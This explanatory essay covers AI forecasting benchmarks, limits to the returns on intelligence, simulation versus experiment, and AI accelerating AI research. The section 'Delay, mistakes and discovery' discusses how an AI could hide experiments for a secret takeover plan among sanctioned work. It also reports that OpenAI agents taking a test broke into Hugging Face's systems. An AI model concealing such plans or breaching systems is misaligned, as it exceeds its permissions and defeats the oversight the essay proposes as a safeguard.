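AI systems have made much faster progress at forecasting public events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. The rest come from databases of statistics on subjects such as prices and armed conflicts.

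A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave superforecasters a score of 0.081, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and no AI system matched it. The best language model then scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which was already better than the typical member of the public.

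By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a different system that scored 71.0 on 400 past questions, compared with 70.9 for the superforecasters. On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

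The human scores in these comparisons are out of date. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench code, adds that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions but has the same weight as their score on 521 database questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

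Much of a good score may come from what human traders already know rather than from the AI system itself. In the test on 400 past questions, a baseline without any language model repeated the market's estimate, or a historical average for the database questions. Only one AI system did significantly better than this baseline overall.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by giving human forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

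| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic, so −20 means that the professionals had typically given the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the AI team had. The difference at −0.26 was far too small to distinguish from chance. However, the four best individual forecasters of the summer were all human.

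An AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines, on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. The humans who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, so the contest with the professionals is the stricter test.

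Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, attributes the improvement mainly to how much research an AI can do. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week. To answer a question about Ethiopia, one system read election results in Amharic from official documents. The documents were public, but few human forecasters would have had the time to find and read them.

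All of these tests cover short periods. The cup's questions run for about four months, and nobody has yet tested AI forecasters rigorously over several years. Questions about the effects of a decision are also largely untested, although they matter most to governments. Predicting how a new law would change the crime rate, for example, is harder than predicting next year's rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). The experts consulted for the article thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

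Financial markets pose a further difficulty because people react to forecasts. If a trader finds a pattern in share prices and bets on it, the bets move the prices and the pattern disappears. AI Impacts therefore thinks markets are better described as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic. An AI that found such a pattern could profit from it for a while, but its own trades would help remove it.

### Whether people are near the ceiling

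Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people already forecast and persuade nearly as well as possible. They consider chess, where machines far surpass people, a misleading example because it depends so much on fast calculation. Geopolitical events involve a lot of chance that no forecaster can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events, especially people who work in teams and use simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

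The forecasting results are compatible with this prediction but don't confirm it. If people are near the ceiling, AI scores should level off at about the human level as models improve; otherwise, they should keep rising. The summer's gain over the spring was not statistically significant, and two seasons are too few to show a plateau. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027, so this may be settled soon. Comparisons among people already show that ordinary forecasters are well below the ceiling. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as other forecasters could 60 days ahead.

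The persuasion experiments are evidence against a general ceiling near human ability, since the AI's effect was 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the human groups. But Narayanan and Kapoor limited their prediction to persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, because people often donate willingly. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, which also suggests that people with better tools could catch up. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not send prepared text. Nobody has tested whether an AI can talk someone into a costly mistake more often than a skilled fraudster can.

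The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term success depends more on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If intelligence helps less with long-term planning, an AI might have little advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term tasks.

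AI Impacts offers another explanation for the Swedish data, which is that chief executives and politicians also need qualities such as charisma. Suppose a company chooses its leader by adding scores for intelligence and charisma. A candidate who scores 6 for intelligence and 9 for charisma would beat one who scores 8 and 6, even if every extra point of intelligence would improve the company's decisions. Such data reflect how organisations choose people, so they are weak evidence about how much intelligence helps once someone has the job.

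Heninger and Johnson also think that Barak and Edelman are wrong to measure a plan's difficulty by how far ahead it reaches, because difficulty also depends on how chaotic the system is. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while a pinball player can't plan two seconds ahead. Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system may also take great intelligence, even if each further increase in intelligence helps less.

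## How far thinking can replace experiments

How much AI could speed up science depends on how long researchers have to wait for experiments and how many of those experiments better thinking could avoid. Two simple calculations show why people who agree about chaos and complexity still expect very different rates of progress.

### A ten-year project

Suppose a project takes ten years, three of them spent thinking and seven spent on experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about a day, but the project still takes seven years. If experiments take up a fraction e of the time and thinking becomes s times faster, then

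speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

With e = 0.7 and s = 1,000, the speed-up is only 1.4. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/e.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept this arithmetic. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because choosing groceries still takes an hour. But they deny that the time spent on experiments would stay fixed, and the overall speedup depends heavily on whether it does.

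| Time spent on experiments | Length of the project | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years, as before | 7.0 years | 1.4 |
| Half as long | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| A tenth as long | 8.4 months | 14 |
| A fiftieth as long | 1.7 months | 70 |

### Choosing better tests

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a bacterium. Testing them one by one takes about 500 trials on average. If the chemist instead tests half the compounds together in one dish, the result rules out 500 candidates at once. Halving the remaining candidates in each trial finds the compound within ten trials.

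No method can reliably identify one compound among 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns of results, whereas ten have 1,024. Even a superintelligence would need ten unless it used tests with more possible results or ruled out some compounds beforehand. Four tests are enough if each has eight distinguishable results. If existing data already eliminate all but 30 compounds, five yes-or-no tests are enough.

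The ten trials can run at the same time. The chemist can number the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary and prepare ten dishes, one for each binary digit. Each compound goes into the dishes for the digits that are 1 in its number, so compound 5, which is 101 in binary, goes into the first and third dishes, counting from the right. The dishes in which the bacteria die show which digits are 1 in the active compound's number. If a trial takes a month, testing the compounds one by one takes about 42 years, ten trials in sequence take ten months, and ten at once take one month.

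If compounds 1 and 2 both kill the bacterium, this design points to compound 3, which may do nothing. If the dishes give a wrong result a tenth of the time, even the best possible design needs about 19 trials instead of ten. Many experiments also don't allow such grouping. A doctor can't give a patient 500 drugs at once to find the one that works, so clinical trials still test drugs almost one by one.

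Good experimental design therefore saves the most time when the possible answers are already known and one test can distinguish between many of them. It saves much less when nobody has thought of the right answer yet, because even a perfect search of the known possibilities won't find it.

### Ways round the waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways in which a fast thinker could reduce the time spent on experiments. Existing observations may already contain the answer. A quick test may be as reliable as a slow one, or many quick, unreliable tests may together replace the slow one. One complicated experiment can answer several questions if the analysis takes little enough effort. An AI could also build equipment that runs experiments faster than people can. Or it could skip the test and build a device that works whichever theory is right.

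Their example of the last method is the GPS satellite. Engineers designed its clock to run with or without Einstein's correction, so an error in the theory would not have ruined the system. This works well when only one question is in doubt, but ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and few devices could work under all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use Einstein as their example of learning from existing observations. Astronomers photographed starlight bending around the Sun during the eclipse of 1919, as general relativity predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers did not need to wait for these photographs, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. They put the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory only in late 1915. The example shows that old data can support a new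 theory. But astronomers had needed many decades of observation to find the oddity, so Einstein's thinking replaced a future experiment only because others had already done the measuring.

The planners of the Human Genome Project, a more ordinary case, expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligent people find and remove bottlenecks. That is fair, but the better methods took more than a decade to arrive, and an estimate of how fast AI could make similar progress depends on how much of that decade was spent thinking.

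In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei tries to quantify the overall effect. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding very little. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence, and lists five factors that limit those returns.

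| Factor | His example |
| --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system much further ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

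Amodei thinks an AI could get round some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is open to larger gains over that period, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

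A tenfold speed-up is a strong claim, because it would require cutting the ten-year project's seven years of experiments to less than one. Amodei expects it mainly because a few discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing. He argues that a shortage of intelligence limits their number, since the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier.

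His best-known example is weaker than it looks. He says biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but they did not suspect that it was part of the bacteria's immune system until about 2005, after they had sequenced enough viruses to recognise viral DNA between the repeats. Experiments confirmed this in 2007. A better thinker would probably have thought of using CRISPR to edit genes sooner, but not 25 years sooner, because the necessary data did not exist for much of that time.

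### Simulators need measurements

Simulation could in principle replace experiments altogether. Chess and Go programs became far better than people by playing against themselves, so an AI might learn engineering or business the same way in a simulated world. The journalist Timothy Lee disputes this in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. He argues that designing a rocket that works in a simulation is different from, and probably easier than, designing one that works in reality, whereas a program that wins at chess has won the real game.

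Lee's main example is the self-driving car company Waymo, which said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. The simulated driving was useful only because Waymo could check its simulator against the real driving. At the time Lee wrote, Waymo's cars still had trouble with things that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic, and did not carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver. Waymo has since opened freeway rides to the public, but it kept collecting real miles throughout, so its progress doesn't show that simulation alone would have been enough.

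Lee also points out that engineers have to decide what a simulator can leave out. If they treat a rocket's fuel as a solid weight, sloshing fuel will never push the simulated rocket off course. To know that sloshing matters, he says, they would need to understand the problem well enough to avoid it in the real rocket. This goes slightly too far, because a simulator that applies the laws of fluids to the fuel will reveal sloshing even if nobody was looking for it. Lee is right about whatever the simulator omits, such as a part that a supplier made badly.

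His argument is strongest for people and organisations. A general simulating an invasion needs to know how many troops the other side has, where they are and whether they will fight, and no AI can work that out from first principles. The argument is weakest where the laws are exact and the relevant facts are few. Simulations of the planets are more informative than any experiment could be. Skala, the learned method for calculating electrons' energies, was trained mostly on computed data.

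### Returns that level off

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, P, which includes machines and manual work, and an intelligence part, I, which includes everything that someone could do remotely. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two parts complement each other, as a cook and a recipe do, and output approaches a limit however much intelligence there is. If ρ is positive, intelligence can stand in for physical work and output has no limit.

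When ρ = −1, this is the formula for the ten-year project, and τ is the share of time spent on experiments. The table shows how output changes from a starting point of P = I = 1 when τ = 0.7 and the physical part stays the same.

| ρ | Output with 1,000 times more intelligence | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| −0.5 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 104 | None |

The answer therefore depends mainly on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI. Kording and Marinescu borrow a value from studies of factories, where machines and workers are complements. They acknowledge this and say they want to turn a dispute about outcomes into one about numbers that economists can estimate.

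They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence already level off. Research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10% a year as the number of researchers grows. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak. Surveys in 2024 found that chatbots saved American workers about 1.4% of their time on average. The last figure is out of date, since AI systems can now do much longer tasks. The decline in research productivity is better evidence, but it could be happening either because thinking helps less than it used to or because the remaining problems need more of it. In the second case, a large supply of cheap intelligence would be especially valuable.

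The assumption that physical production stays fixed matters as much as ρ. An AI that designed cheaper robots and faster laboratory equipment would raise P as well as I. Kording and Marinescu expect this to happen slowly, because the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. If AI can speed that up, the limit in the table rises with P.

### The falling apple

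Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes an ambitious claim about how much can be learned from little data. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and stars begin to flicker in a pattern, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks, people have received a single picture of four million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third after that. Scientists use the years between pictures to work out the physics of the world that sent them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and would be seriously considering it, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

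Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, but argues that people come nowhere near it. One more binary digit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. The same limit requires ten tests for 1,000 compounds. An ideal reasoner would consider every theory that a computer could run, giving each a starting weight that halves with every extra binary digit in its shortest program. A theory whose program is 1,000 digits longer than its rival's would then need about 1,000 digits' worth of favourable evidence to catch up, and even a small photograph contains millions of digits.

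titotal, the pseudonymous physicist who posed the band-gap problem, replied in 2023 that the pictures don't contain the right evidence. titotal produced simulated images of an apple and a blade of grass without using Newtonian gravity or relativity at all. Three frames are consistent with countless laws, and the simplest is that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. Nothing in them shows that gravity weakens with distance, which is the central fact of Newton's theory.

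Three frames from an ordinary webcam cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which the apple falls roughly 2 cm. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion. That would shift the apple by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. So although the webcam may record millions of digits, almost none of them help distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's.

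Some of titotal's readers objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the AI would consider relativity, not that it could confirm it. One argued that Einstein's equations may be about as simple as Newton's to someone who knows the mathematics well. titotal granted that relativity was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including how light and magnetism behave, but doubted that it would be the simplest explanation for an AI that had seen only three pictures. Another reader pointed out that the AI would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, at a fruit, on a planet, and that describing all this takes far more digits than describing the laws of physics. A defender of Yudkowsky's broader argument declined to defend the claim about three frames, calling it stronger than the argument needed.

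titotal has the better of the dispute about the apple, but it hardly affects real AI systems, which can read about relativity in a textbook. What they lack is particular facts. titotal gives the example of an AI that has to guess a password after a week of conversation with its owner, when the password is the name of the owner's first cat. The AI could infer a great deal about the owner's age and education, but someone else named the cat, and the conversation contains almost no evidence about that person's taste. In another discussion, a reader suggested that an AI should rarely need experiments because the laws of physics fit on a postcard. Someone replied that even an AI powerful enough to derive biology from physics would still have to find out what a dog is.

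### Experiments inside a calculation

Experiments can also help with computation. Since about 2008 Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa, John Tucker and colleagues have studied what a computer gains if it can consult a physical experiment during a calculation. In their standard example, a cannon fires a particle at the edge of a wedge. The particle bounces upwards if it passes above the edge and downwards if it passes below. The computer sets the height of the cannon and observes which way the particle goes. Each shot halves the range of possible positions for the edge, which gives one more binary digit of the edge's position.

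In an idealised world with a perfectly sharp edge, this makes the computer more powerful than any ordinary one. The edge's position has infinitely many digits, which could encode a table of answers to questions that no algorithm can solve. In polynomial time, the computer could read a polynomially long part of that table. The extra power comes from information already in the edge's position, so the computer gets nothing useful unless the digits happen to contain the answers.

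More realistic versions help much less. If the edge is slightly rounded, a particle that hits close to the top moves away very slowly, and each further digit takes about twice as long as the last. If the cannon's aim has a random error of fixed size, the computer has to average many shots, and each further digit needs about four times as many as the last. In both cases the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the time. If the first digit takes a second, a million seconds gives about 20 digits with the rounded edge and about ten with the unsteady cannon. Beggs, Costa, Tucker and colleagues conjecture that every realistic measurement has a similar limit.

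This logarithm, which also limits forecasts of a chaotic system, applies to measuring one quantity ever more finely. Most useful experiments instead measure many things coarsely. A DNA sequencer reads billions of letters, each with only four possible values, and the information it yields grows in proportion to the time it runs. An AI that needed data would therefore get more information from many rough measurements than from a few extremely precise ones.

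### Delay, mistakes and discovery

Some accounts of how an AI might seize power assume that it could work out a complicated plan in secret and carry it out correctly the first time. titotal considers one such plan, which depends on several technologies that don't exist yet, and estimates a greater than 99% chance that at least one step is practically impossible to compute. titotal adds that this is only weak evidence about other plans. The estimate is a guess, but titotal's conclusions from it don't depend on the exact number.

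If an AI has to experiment, the plan takes longer, because each test needs equipment, materials and often people. Since the AI needs experiments only where its calculations are unreliable, it will also make mistakes, some of which can't be undone. Someone might also notice the experiments. If each has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, ten carry an 18% risk, and 500 are almost certain to expose it. titotal therefore suggests that watching for unexplained experiments by AI systems could be a valuable safety measure.

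The better an AI is at designing tests, the fewer it needs. If it ran 500, it would almost certainly be discovered, but if it ran ten, it would have a fairly good chance of escaping notice. An AI that already works as a researcher could hide its own tests among the ones people have asked for. It could also choose a plan that relies on things it can predict, as a good pinball player does.

Experiments on computers are a harder case for titotal's argument, because they are quick and need no laboratory. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People discovered the attack, as titotal would expect, but only after it was over. Delay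 and discovery protect much better against plans that depend on new physical technology than against plans that need only software.

### Research on AI itself

AI research is unusual because most of its experiments are computations. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model and measures the result. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so AI could speed up this field more than most. In the 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought this would matter less than people imagine because physical and social limits would still hold back the rest of science.

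Amodei's later essays put more weight on AI speeding up its own development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, and that within one or two years one generation of AI might build the next by itself. By autumn he was worried enough to call for a slowdown, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. These statements don't contradict the 2024 essay, which was about progress outside AI.

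The arithmetic of the ten-year project still applies, with training runs in place of laboratory work. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, three for research and three for computation, and each generation halves the research time for the next. In the middle column, the computation still takes three months each time. In the right-hand column, each generation also finds ways to cut the computation by a fifth.

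| Generation | Months, if only the work gets faster | Months, if the computation shrinks too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The pace never quite doubles in the middle column, but it keeps rising in the right-hand column. If the right-hand pattern continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 21 months. That can't happen, because every training run needs some computation, but the pace could rise a long way before that requirement limits it. The pace could also stall early, because developers have usually improved their models partly by using more computation for each one. More chips would help, but the factories that make them take years to build.

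The available evidence suggests a large change in AI research, but not yet an explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of research. The two findings are consistent, because if 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace that way would mean removing half of the work. This calculation is rough, because AI also does things that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

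*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal limits on the speed of AI development to stop it from becoming fully automated. As a first step, Anthropic has promised not to use a new leading model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. Like a slow experiment, this rule adds a fixed delay, but its effect is weak because older models can continue the research in the meantime. The mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticizes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Two weeks is about 8% of a six-month development cycle, so the comparison is reasonable at the present pace. If the cycle shrank to a month, the delay would take up nearly half of it.
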